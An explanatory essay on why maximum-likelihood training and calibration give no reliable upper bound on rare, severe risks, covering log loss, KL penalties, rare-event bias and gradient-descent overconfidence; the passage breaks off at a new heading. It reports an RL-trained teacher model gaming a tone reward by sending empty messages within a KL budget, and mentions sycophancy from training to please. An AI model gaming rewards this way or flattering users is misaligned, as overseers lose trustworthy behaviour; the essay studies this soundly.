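# Why maximum-likelihood training gives no calibrated safety guarantee for rare, severe outcomes

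## Maximum likelihood, calibration and what a safety guarantee would be

Maximum likelihood fits a probability model to data by choosing the parameter values under which the observed data are most probable. Developers train most classifiers this way, and they also use it for the first and largest stage of training large language models. The resulting models tend to predict well on average over data like the training data. It is much less clear whether their probabilities are reliable for events that are both rare and severe, such as a flood or a catastrophic action by an AI system.

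The claim examined here is that a good fit to the data does not, by itself, put a trustworthy upper limit on the probability of a rare, severe outcome. The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He argued that maximum likelihood tends to pick one of the many explanations that fit the data, which leaves a model "sometimes confidently wrong", possibly about something human survival depends on.

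### Likelihood and log loss

A town has three kinds of day (dry, rainy and snowy), and its record of ten days has seven dry, two rainy and one snowy. A model of this weather is three probabilities that add up to one. Its likelihood is the probability it gives to the whole record. If the days are independent, that is the product of the ten daily probabilities. For the model 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 the likelihood is 0.7⁷ × 0.2² × 0.1, or about 329 in a million, and no other model gives a higher likelihood.

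Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms. The log loss for one day is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, and the log loss on a record is the average over its days. Machine-learning papers usually call it cross-entropy, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, the model with the highest likelihood also has the lowest log loss.

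| Model (dry, rainy, snowy) | Likelihood of the ten days | Average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 329 in a million | 0.802 |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 61 in a million | 0.970 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 17 in a million | 1.099 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0 | infinite |

The last model gave snow a probability of zero, so a single snowy day gave it the worst possible score. As the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out, cases in which the model gave the true outcome a low probability can dominate the log loss, and a single case at probability zero makes it infinite. But this penalty applies only to events that occur in the record. Without the snowy day, the model that best fits the remaining nine days gives snow a probability of exactly zero.

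### Why the true probabilities minimise log loss

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if no forecast gives a forecaster a better expected score than stating her true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives her a worse one. Log loss is strictly proper, so a forecaster worsens her expected score if she exaggerates the probability of the likeliest outcome, even though the formula uses only the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred.

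Suppose the town's true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A forecaster who states 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 has a slightly lower log loss on dry days but a much higher one on other days, so her expected log loss is 0.970, against 0.802 for the truth. In general, if the true probabilities are p and the stated ones q, the extra expected loss is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the outcomes. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. This follows because ln x is at most x − 1, so the sum of p × ln(q/p) is at most the sum of (q − p), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one.

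Gneiting and Raftery treat maximum likelihood as a special case of fitting by a strictly proper score, and note that the fitted parameter approaches the true one as the amount of data grows without limit. This assumes the model family contains the true distribution.

Critics of maximum likelihood can accept all of this. Given unlimited data from the situations that matter, a model flexible enough to express the truth, and an optimiser that finds the best setting, maximum likelihood would yield the right probability for every event, including floods. The dispute is about finite data, imperfect models and new situations. These problems are hardest to avoid for rare, severe events because the record contains so few of them.

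### What a language model's probabilities are about

Pretraining a language model applies the method of the weather example at a much larger scale. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The probability of a whole document is the product of these next-token probabilities, so lowering the average loss raises the likelihood of the training text. Pretraining produces a base model.

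A base model's probabilities describe which word is likely to come next, not whether a sentence is true. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a training text that contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", which establishes only that someone wrote it. They add that an instruction to make only true statements does not remove this difference, because people who receive that instruction still sometimes lie or make mistakes. Even a perfectly fitted base model, asked about a hazard, would therefore give the distribution of what people write about it.

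Developers then change the base model in post-training. Instruction tuning usually keeps the log loss but applies it to selected requests paired with good replies, so the model fits a distribution the developer chose. Reinforcement learning uses a different objective. The model generates replies, a human or automatic grader scores them, and training raises the probability of replies that score well. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, object that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs for their downstream effects on the evaluators' preferences. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear, to the same practice of training models to please.

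Whether or not that diagnosis is right, the result about proper scoring no longer applies unless the reward is itself a proper score. If a post-trained model gives the same reply 99 times in 100, graders probably liked replies of that kind, but such replies need not be right 99 times in 100.

### Calibration, and the forecaster who always gives the average

Calibration means that predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid explained it with a weather forecaster. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30 percent of the days when he puts the chance of rain near 30 percent, and the same holds for every other figure he uses. Dawid cites earlier work showing that experienced weather forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated. He also warned that calibration does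 not make forecasts good, since a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is also well calibrated.

This weakness becomes dangerous when the forecast is for floods. Suppose a town floods on one day in 1,000. Anna forecasts a 0.1% chance of a flood every morning. Ben checks a gauge upstream. The river is high on one day in 100, and the town floods on one in ten of those days and never on other days. Ben therefore forecasts 10% when the river is high and zero otherwise. Both are perfectly calibrated, but when the river is high, Anna's forecast is a hundred times too low. A town that evacuates whenever the forecast exceeds 2% would never evacuate on her advice.

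Anna's forecasts have the higher log loss, at 0.0079 nats a day against 0.0033 for Ben's. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) splits the expected loss under a proper score into a calibration error and a refinement error, which reflects how badly the forecasts separate cases that differ. Anna's calibration error is zero, so her whole disadvantage is refinement error. Gneiting and Raftery similarly note that climatological forecasts, which repeat the historical average, are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability too widely.

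Calibration is thus always relative to a set of cases, and Dawid shows how the choice of set can reveal a forecaster's errors. A forecaster who treats days as independent, and each day forecasts roughly the frequency of rain so far, will be calibrated over all days. But if rain tends to follow rain, his forecasts will be too low on every day that follows a rainy one. For flood safety, the set that matters is the days when the river is high, and an auditor can identify those days only if she knows about the gauge.

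Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) found in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that maximum-likelihood training should often, though not always, produce calibration over the whole population. Suppose it rains on only 30 percent of the days for which a model forecasts a 40 percent chance of rain. Changing every 40 percent forecast to 30 percent would lower the model's log loss. More generally, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs can lower its expected loss under a strictly proper score. A large neural network can learn simple relabellings, so one trained until no such easy gains remain should be close to calibrated, even if its predictions are far from the true probabilities.

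Simpler models can be miscalibrated even when they minimize log loss. Błasiok and colleagues construct a case in which the true probability of an event is 0 on one stretch of a line, one half on the next, and 1 on the last. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the curve with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated. Logistic regression could also forecast a constant one half, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

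This work is evidence against a careless version of the claim, because a large network trained well on plenty of data may well be nearly calibrated over the population that supplied the data. (The analysis assumes that training minimises loss on that population itself, which is reasonable, according to the paper, for language models that see each text about once.) Calibration over the population does not help the flooded town, though. Anna only ever states one number, and no relabelling of it lowers her loss, so she fully meets the condition.

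### Chance and missing knowledge

A probability of one half can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. A fair coin lands heads half the time, and studying it for longer will not improve the forecast. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, with nothing to indicate which, the right forecast for the first toss is also one half, but that toss reveals how every later one will land. Statisticians call the uncertainty about the fair coin aleatoric, from the Latin for dice, and the uncertainty about the second coin epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge.

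A single probability does not show how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from lack of knowledge. Ben's 10 percent on high-river days might be based on decades of gauge readings, in which case the uncertainty is mostly chance, as far as he can tell. Or it might be based on two competing theories about whether an old dam will hold, in which case an engineer's inspection could move the probability close to zero or one.

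Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe epistemic uncertainty as what remains when there are too few data to determine the correct theory. They measure it by how the posterior (the probability of each theory given the data) is spread across the competing theories. The data usually narrow down the theories for common events but often don't for rare ones, and when they don't, most of the uncertainty is epistemic.

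### What "guarantee" can mean

A town council that asks for a guarantee about its flood warnings might get a bound on the average failure rate, or on the expected loss, over a stated population of cases, for instance "over all days, at most one in 1,000 brings a flood without a warning". Calibration is also a statement about averages over a population. If floods are rare enough, Anna, a forecaster who never warns anybody, satisfies the one-in-1,000 bound, and the council learns nothing from it about the morning when the river is high. The bound also no longer applies if the population changes, for instance because someone builds a new dam.

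The council might instead get statistical confidence from tests. If officials watch the system for 300 days and see no unannounced flood, they can state with 95 percent confidence that such floods come on fewer than one day in 100. The 95 percent describes the procedure, because if the true rate were one in 100 or worse, 300 days without an unannounced flood would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The statement covers only days like those in the test, and the test cannot show that the true rate is much below one in 100. Anna would get through the same 300 days without a missed flood about three times in four.

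Critics of maximum likelihood usually have a stricter guarantee in mind, one that limits the probability of harm from each action in each situation, given everything known at the time. Bengio aimed for this in his 2024 post. For each context and proposed action, his system would look for a plausible hypothesis under which the probability of harm exceeds a threshold, and would reject the action if it found one. He hoped that with more computing power the assurance would converge to an exact upper bound on the risk.

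Even a bound of this kind depends on the available information. Dawid doubted that one can usually speak of the "true" probability of rain on a particular day, as opposed to a forecast given certain information. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues accordingly states its safety result relative to the posterior, meaning what one could reasonably anticipate from the data and prior assumptions, rather than relative to the true workings of the world. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, which would require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It does not cover harm from ordinary, uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or computing power, or address whether the data contain enough information to recognise the hazard.

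## What a low average log loss says about a rare event

Maximum-likelihood training lowers a model's average log loss, but a few lines of algebra show that a mistake about a single rare event adds very little to that average. This matters to a town that wants an upper limit on the risk from one particular hazard, because the average loss can be low even when the model is wrong about that hazard.

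### The cost of a wrong forecast

Suppose a dam fails on any given day with true probability p, and a model puts the probability at q. On a day when the dam fails, the model's log loss is −ln q. On any other day it is −ln(1 − q). The expected log loss is therefore −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). A forecaster who knows the truth has the same expression with p in place of q, and subtracting hers from the model's gives the excess:

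excess = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the KL divergence for an event that either happens or doesn't. When p and q are both small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the second term is close to q − p. That leaves

excess ≈ p ln(p/q) − p + q

If the true probability is one in a million, a model that understates it a thousandfold, at one in a billion, has an expected excess log loss of about 0.0000059 nats a day. Overstating it a thousandfold, at one in 1,000, gives an excess of about 0.00099 nats a day, roughly 168 times as much. Almost all of this larger excess comes from the final q in the formula, which is the loss the model incurs on every day the dam holds.

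Despite this asymmetry, the true probability still has the lowest expected loss, so log loss is not a biased score. A forecaster who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in a billion does best by stating the average, about one in 2,000. But for rare events, log loss roughly tracks the absolute size of an error. If the true probability is one in a million, a forecast of one in 1,000 is off by about a thousandth, while a forecast of one in a billion is off by about a millionth. A dam inspector may well care more about the second error, but log loss does not account for the harm a failure would do.

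Log loss penalises understating a risk without limit, but only when the event happens. If the dam fails, the model that gave one in a billion has a loss of 20.7 nats, against 13.8 for the true probability, and the loss would keep growing as q approached zero. The average multiplies that penalty by p, and the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the error. Understating the risk a millionfold instead of a thousandfold raises the excess average loss from 5.9 to 12.8 millionths of a nat. To have as high an average loss as the model that gave one in 1,000, a model that understates the risk would have to give a probability with more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. Only a forecast of exactly zero has an infinite expected loss, and the usual output layer of a neural network never gives exactly zero, apart from rounding.

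These log-loss penalties matter because a model of limited size can't fit every case equally well. An improvement of 0.001 nats on everyday cases outweighs the combined penalty for understating about 169 separate one-in-a-million hazards a thousandfold each. A training run that made this trade would still lower the average log loss, which is its objective.

### From a low loss back to the probability

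The formula also gives the highest true probability consistent with a given forecast and excess loss. Suppose a model's average log loss is within 0.01 nats of the lowest possible value, and it predicts dam failure with probability one in a billion. Setting the excess to 0.01 and solving for p shows that the true probability could be as high as about 8 in 10,000, which is 800,000 times the forecast. The same limit applies if dam failure is only one of many outcomes the model predicts, because combining outcomes never increases the KL divergence.

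Pinsker's inequality limits how much two distributions can differ in the probability they give to any event. The limit is the square root of half their KL divergence, or about 0.07 for a divergence of 0.01 nats.

| Excess log loss (nats) | Highest true probability if the model predicts 1 in a billion | Pinsker's limit on the absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 in 10,000 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 |
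| 0.0001 | 1.2 in 100,000 | 0.007 |
| 0.000001 | 2.3 in 10 million | 0.0007 |

For common events, a limit of 0.07 is informative. If the model forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain, the true probability is between about 23 and 37 percent. For the dam, the same limit allows any probability from zero to 7 percent. The bounds in the middle column are much tighter because they account for how small the forecast is, but even they guarantee a true probability below one in a million only if the excess is below about 5.9 millionths of a nat. Pinsker's inequality alone would require an excess below two trillionths of a nat for the same guarantee.

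The problem is worse if the danger is concentrated in a few recognisable situations. Suppose that a particular crack in the dam always leads to failure within a day, but the model still assigns failure a probability of one in a billion when the crack appears. Each such day adds 20.7 nats of excess loss. If the crack appears on fewer than about one day in 2,000, the average excess stays under 0.01 nats, even though the model assigns almost no probability to a certain failure on those days.

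All of this assumes that someone knows the excess, but in practice nobody does. The measured loss is the excess plus an unavoidable part that comes from chance. In the example of the town's weather, the unavoidable part was 0.802 nats, but calculating it requires the true probabilities. A developer who measures a loss of 0.81 on real data can't tell whether the model is nearly perfect or a better one would reach 0.6. Comparing two models on the same data cancels the unavoidable part, but it shows only which model is better, not how far the better one is from the truth.

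Changing to another proper score does not remove the difficulty for the most extreme outcomes. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, consider quantities such as the extreme value index, which describes how slowly the probability of ever larger floods falls off. Mixing even a small share of a heavy-tailed distribution into a thin-tailed one gives the mixture the heavy-tailed index. Suppose a score always gave the correct index the best expected value. The thin-tailed index would then score better on the thin-tailed distribution, and the heavy-tailed index would score better on the heavy-tailed one. The expected score of a fixed answer changes linearly with the mixing share, so the two indices must tie at some mixture. But the heavy-tailed index is the only correct answer for that mixture and should score better, so no such score exists.

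Brehmer and Strokorb also show that asking forecasters for their whole distribution does not solve this problem, because under any proper scoring rule, two forecasts with arbitrarily different tail behaviour can get almost the same expected score. Their result does not apply to the probability of a single named event, such as a flood above ten metres, which log loss does identify given unlimited data. But no expected score can determine how the probabilities behave as the level rises without limit.

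### What a finite record adds

The losses so far have been expected values, as if the developer had unlimited data, but a real record may not contain the event at all. Suppose the developer has a million daily records, from 1,000 similar dams over about three years, and the true failure rate is one in a million per dam per day. The probability that the record contains no failures is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. If it contains none, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the failure rate is zero.

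On a record with no failures, the overconfident model also wins the comparison. Over the million days, the model that says one in a billion has a total loss of 0.001 nats on the question of dam failure, and the model that gives the true probability has a total loss of 1 nat. A single failure would reverse the order, with totals of 20.7 and 14.8 nats. So in more than a third of such records, choosing the model with the lower loss means choosing the one that understates the risk a thousandfold. (How many trials it takes to bound a rare failure by testing is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

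The observed frequency is nevertheless unbiased. Records with one failure give the true rate, those with two or more give at least double, and the average over all possible records is exactly one in a million. Bias appears when a model uses the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), as logistic regression does. A record with no failures then gives minus infinity, which no finite overestimate can offset.

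The best-known study of this problem is King and Zeng's *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), a political science paper on predicting wars. Its data covered every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War. Of the 303,814 cases, 1,042 were at war. Logistic regression models the log-odds of war as a constant (the intercept) plus a weighted sum of a case's features.

They explain the bias by imagining all the cases lined up by a single feature that makes war more likely. There are enough peaceful cases to show clearly how far up the line they reach. But with only five wars in the record, the lowest of the five almost certainly lies above the lowest point at which a war could occur. A cutoff based on this record will be too high, so the estimated probability of war will be too low.

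For a simplified model with one feature whose weight is already known, King and Zeng derive an approximate bias in the intercept of

(π̄ − 0.5) / (n π̄ (1 − π̄))

where n is the number of cases and π̄ is the average probability of the event. For a rare event this is close to minus one divided by twice the expected number of events. Ten expected events give a bias of about −0.05, which lowers the estimated odds by 5 percent, whether those events come from 1,000 cases or from ten million. One expected event gives −0.5, which would lower the odds by 39 percent, but the formula is (in their words) a "rough approximation" and can hardly hold where a third of records contain no event.

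A second error comes from treating the estimated parameters as certain. If the log-odds of war are −7, the probability is about 0.09 percent. If the log-odds are equally likely to be −6 or −8, the probability is the average of 0.25 and 0.03 percent, or 0.14 percent. Maximum likelihood produces a single set of parameters, so predictions based on it leave out this uncertainty. King and Zeng's preferred method corrects the bias and then averages over the remaining uncertainty, and both steps usually raise the estimate for a rare event.

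In simulations with 20,000 cases and an event rate of 0.15 percent, their method's probability estimates differed from those of ordinary logistic regression by up to 1.8 percentage points. It also changed the estimated relative risk (how many times likelier the event is in a high-risk case than in a low-risk one) by 53.5 percent. They concluded that no sample is large enough to avoid the problem if the event is rare enough. These figures measure the difference between the two methods, not their error against the true values, though their method usually had the smaller error in their other simulations.

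Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, point out that a logistic regression with an intercept, fitted by maximum likelihood, has an average forecast exactly equal to the observed share of events. King and Zeng note the same constraint. In their simulations, the estimated weight on the feature was too large and partly made up for an intercept that was too small. The errors therefore shift predicted risk from some cases to others, rather than understating rare risks across the board.

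Correcting bias in the log-odds can make the predicted probabilities too high on average. Puhr and colleagues give an example with 100 people without a risk factor, 5 of whom had the event, and 5 people with the risk factor, 1 of whom did. Maximum likelihood gives the groups probabilities of 5 and 20 percent. Firth's correction, a standard remedy for the bias, in this example adds half a person to each group's counts of people with and without the event. The probabilities become 5.4 and 25 percent, which makes the average forecast 11.6 percent too high. King and Zeng's preferred estimator doubles that upward bias, which they accept in exchange for a smaller typical error.

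For the million days without a dam failure, Firth's correction would replace the estimate of zero with about one in two million. This is more sensible than zero, but it comes from the half-failure that the method adds, and adding a whole failure would double it. When the record contains no events, any estimate above zero depends on an assumption made beforehand.

### Why the calibration theorem is about averages

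No real model exactly meets the condition that Błasiok and colleagues give for perfect calibration, that no relabelling of its forecasts lowers its expected loss. They therefore also prove a version for models that come close. It uses two quantities. The first, g, is the most log loss one could save by adjusting the model's forecasts gently, which means moving the log-odds by at most 4 and treating similar forecasts similarly. The second, c, is a measure of calibration error. To compute it, one takes the difference between outcome and forecast in each case, multiplies it by a weight between −1 and 1 that varies gradually with the forecast, and averages over all cases, using whichever weights make the result largest. The theorem for log loss is

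2c² ≤ g ≤ 4c

A model is therefore close to calibrated exactly when adjusting its predictions can reduce its log loss only slightly. If the largest possible reduction is 0.01 nats, the calibration error is at most about 0.07. Pinsker's inequality gives the same figure, and the paper shows that the constants cannot be improved.

They also identify a form of training that must produce good calibration. Suppose training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ for each unit of the model's complexity, and any gentle adjustment of the forecasts adds at most one unit. Then the calibration error is at most the square root of λ. If an adjustment could reduce the squared error by more than λ, the trained model would not have minimised the total.

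The model that always forecasts a one-in-a-billion chance of dam failure, when the dam fails one day in a million, has a calibration error of about one in a million. The largest adjustment the theorem allows would raise its forecast to about 55 in a billion and lower its average log loss by 0.0000039 nats. A developer who stopped training once no adjustment could lower the loss by more than 0.00001 nats would leave this forecast unchanged, and could correctly state that the model's calibration error was below 0.003. For the square-root bound to guarantee an error below one in a million, λ would have to be below one in a trillion.

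The theorem is correct, but the calibration error is an average over the whole population, so ignoring an event that occurs once in a million cases can change it by only about a millionth.

### When training seeks out the unlikely act

A forecast that is slightly too high adds very little to the log loss. If a model gives a probability q of one in a million to an act that never occurs, the true probability p is zero and the excess loss is about q, or a millionth of a nat. This error matters when developers use the model's probabilities to restrain a second stage of training.

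Reinforcement learning raises the probability of replies that earn a high reward. Since rewards are imperfect, developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by the new model's KL divergence from the base. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best balances reward against this penalty. That policy multiplies each reply's base probability by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

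Suppose the base model gives some act a probability of one in a million, and the act earns one more unit of reward than the alternatives, which all earn the same. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the act's probability rises to 2 percent. With β at 0.05, the factor is 485 million and the new model performs the act more than 99 percent of the time.

A fixed limit on the KL divergence from the base model has the same weakness. If a policy always takes an act that the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability, that act adds ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, to the divergence once. The rest of the conversation adds almost nothing if the base model assigns high probability to everything that follows.

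Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trace the problem to the direction of each divergence. Maximum likelihood keeps the divergence of the trusted humans from the imitator small, so the imitator must give reasonable probability to what the humans do. Safety requires a small divergence of the new policy from the humans, which is not guaranteed even if the new policy stays close to the imitator. Suppose the humans never take some act, the imitator takes it with a tiny probability, and the new policy copies the imitator exactly. The humans' divergence from the imitator is tiny and the new policy's divergence from the imitator is zero, but the new policy's divergence from the humans is infinite.

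Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that treats every computer program as a possible description of how the humans behave, and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. Take any program that has predicted the humans well, and add an instruction to pursue near-maximal reward once a particular event has happened. If the event has never happened, both programs have made identical predictions, so the altered one has a lower weight only because it is longer. The extra instruction is short if the event and the reward are simple to describe. Once the event occurs, the imitator must give the reward-seeking behaviour at least a small probability, set by the length of the instruction. A reinforcement learner can then adopt that behaviour while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator within a limit set by the same length, even if no human would ever behave that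 way.

More training data hardly helps. As more simple events occur in the data, the simplest event that has not yet occurred takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

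They also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an openly available language model, played a student and a copy trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. They built the teacher's network so that its total divergence from the original Mixtral over the 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

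With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides were sending empty messages, the base model assigned a high probability to more of them. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns and little afterwards. With 10 nats, the teacher shifted toward the same behavior but less successfully. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's in 89 percent of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher's in 85 percent.

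A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If so, the trained teacher was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts. Longer conversations with the same budget did not weaken the effect, and with a budget of 20 nats they made silence more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count the total divergence over a conversation. Ten nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats a token, which sounds like a strict limit.

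The experiment's outcome is much milder than the catastrophe that motivates the theorem, since a silent teacher is only unhelpful. Mixtral is also not the idealised imitator, and by the paper's own account the tests did not check one step of the argument, the claim that behaviour earning near-maximal reward tends to be simple. But the tests do show a reinforcement learner finding and amplifying behaviour that the base model rarely produces, within a limit that looks tight.

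Replacing KL divergence with another measure does not obviously solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, does worse. Under it, the only acts that become more probable are those that maximise the reward, even if the base is a perfect copy of the trusted humans. With a perfect base, a KL limit would rule out anything the humans never do. They propose changing the imitator so that it gives each act the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that remains plausible, and uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. If the true description of the humans is among those hypotheses, the imitator never overstates the probability of an act, and a KL limit relative to it is at least as strict as one relative to the humans themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for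 a large model, and if its hypotheses disagreed too much, it would ask for help instead of acting.

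## Why a model that fits its data can be confidently wrong

Maximum likelihood compares theories only by the probability they assign to the training data. It can't distinguish between two theories that agree about everything in that data but disagree about something outside it. Bengio (2024) and Bengio et al. (2025) argue that this is why trained models sometimes give confident answers that their data don't support.

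### One explanation out of many

Several explanations usually fit a finite dataset. A neural network with fixed weights represents one of them, or one blend of them, and many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. The training loss doesn't reward a network for covering all the explanations that fit, so training ends at one setting, which depends on factors such as the network's design and its random starting weights. If that setting implies that an action is harmless, the network gives the action a low probability of harm, even if an equally good explanation implies that it is dangerous. Developers are unlikely to notice, because they can't tell from the weights which explanation the network represents.

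Suppose the operators of a dam want to empty its reservoir quickly, which nobody has ever done. Engineers have two theories. The first is that the dam's core is sound, in which case emptying the reservoir quickly cannot damage the dam. The second is that the core contains a weak layer, in which case there is a 10 percent chance of collapse. Both theories assign the same probability to each day's records and are equally simple, so each has a posterior probability of one half.

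A model that has settled on the sound-core theory gives a risk of zero. The posterior predictive, which averages the theories' forecasts, is 5 percent. An operator who relies on the most cautious plausible theory would use 10 percent. Five percent is the right figure for weighing expected costs, and it also has the lowest expected log loss because it is the average. But training never measures that loss, because the record contains no quick emptying.

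Maximum likelihood allows the 5 percent answer, but a network that gives it has the same training loss as one that gives zero, 10 percent or any other number. The answer is therefore arbitrary and can be too high as easily as too low.

When a planner uses the model to choose safe actions, the errors become one-sided, toward underestimating risk. Suppose the planner can choose among 20 untested actions, each with two theories like those about the dam, and the model has in effect picked one theory at random for each action. It assigns zero risk to about ten of the actions, and the planner will choose from those ten. On the evidence, each still carries a 5 percent risk. If the planner takes ten such actions and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 40 percent. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with planners that search an overconfident model for high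 rewards and find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. They extend the argument to instructions. A safety rule may have several plausible readings, and a system that settles on one may pick a reading with a loophole.

Averaging over theories also has a weakness, because the result depends on the prior. Bengio suggests a prior that halves a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, like the prior of Cohen and colleagues' idealised imitator. If the weak-layer theory took ten more bits to describe than the sound-core theory, its posterior probability would be about one in 1,000, and the predicted risk would fall from 5 percent to about one in 10,000. The number of bits depends on the language used for the description, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose that language is an important question.

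### When more observations do not help

In the dam example, one quick emptying would provide some evidence about the theories. Some disagreements persist however long the record grows, as long as it contains only observations. Suppose that a dam has a gate, that the bank beside it sometimes slips, and that 1,000 days of records look like this:

| | Gate open | Gate shut |
|---|---|---|
| Bank slipped | 2 days | 98 days |
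| Bank held | 198 days | 702 days |

The bank slipped on 1 percent of the days when the gate was open and on about 12 percent of the days when it was shut. Perhaps opening the gate relieves the pressure on the bank. Or perhaps the gate has no effect, the bank slips on 10 percent of all days, and operators who find a slip in the morning nearly always leave the gate shut. With suitable numbers, both theories give the same probability for every combination of gate position and slip or no slip, so their likelihoods would still be equal after a million days.

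The theories differ on what would happen if the council ordered the gate open every day. The risk of a slip would be 1 percent if the gate protects the bank and 10 percent if it does not. Statisticians call such an order an intervention, because it overrides whatever normally determines the gate's position. Bengio points out that even infinite observational data can be consistent with several causal models. Causal graphs compatible with the same distribution form a Markov equivalence class.

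A network fitted to this record would forecast a 1 percent risk when the gate is open. That is correct while the operators keep to their habits, but it may be ten times too low under the council's order. A Bayesian who considers the theories equally likely would forecast 5.5 percent under that order, and only an experiment, such as opening the gate on days chosen at random, would change her forecast, not further observation.

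### Confidence that grows with training time

One reason a network's answer can be extreme is that, on some data, the log loss pushes probabilities towards zero and one.

Logistic regression gives an event the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a weighted sum of the case's features. The data are linearly separable if some weights make s positive in every case where the event happened and negative in every other case. Doubling those weights doubles every s, which moves every probability closer to the recorded outcome and lowers the loss. Therefore no finite weights minimise the loss, and any method that drives the loss towards zero makes the weights grow without limit.

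Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast this happens under gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. The margin m is the distance of s from zero on the correct side. When m is large, a case adds about e^(−m) to the loss, and each step raises m by an amount proportional to e^(−m). So e^m grows by a roughly constant amount per step, and after t steps m is about ln t. The probability given to the wrong outcome therefore shrinks like 1/t for the cases closest to the boundary. The boundary also moves to the position that leaves the largest gap to the closest cases on either side.

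Suppose a record of dams shows that none failed in storms of 150 mm of rain or less, all failed in storms of 200 mm or more, and no storm fell in between. The model's decision boundary settles at 175 mm. A storm of 160 mm is three-fifths of the way from the boundary to the wettest harmless storm, so its predicted probability of failure shrinks like 1/t^0.6, where t is the number of training steps. Ignoring a constant factor, that is about one in 4,000 after a million steps and one in 250,000 after a billion. The probability keeps falling even though the record contains no evidence about storms of 160 mm and training adds no new data.

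The theorem assumes a linear model, separable data, a fixed and small enough step size, and a loss whose slope shrinks exponentially, such as log loss. It also assumes that developers neither stop training early nor penalise large weights, since either would keep the weights finite. Soudry and colleagues prove the result for deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer once the pattern of active units has stopped changing. The popular optimiser Adam leads to a different boundary.

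Records of rare events easily meet the separability condition. A record with no events is separable if the model has an intercept, because a large negative intercept fits every case. Pretraining text does not meet this condition, because the same words can continue in many ways and no setting of the weights can predict every continuation with certainty. The result matters more for classifiers that developers train over many passes through labelled examples.

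Soudry and colleagues saw the predicted pattern when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They held back some images for validation.

| Passes through the data | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The classifier made fewer mistakes as training went on, but its validation loss more than doubled. If nearly all of that loss came from misclassified images, the average loss per mistake rose from about 4 nats to about 13. Soudry and colleagues say that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and they advise developers to watch the error rate instead. This is sensible for someone who only needs the right label, but someone who uses the probabilities to decide whether an action is safe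 would do better to watch the loss.

### Confidence far from the data

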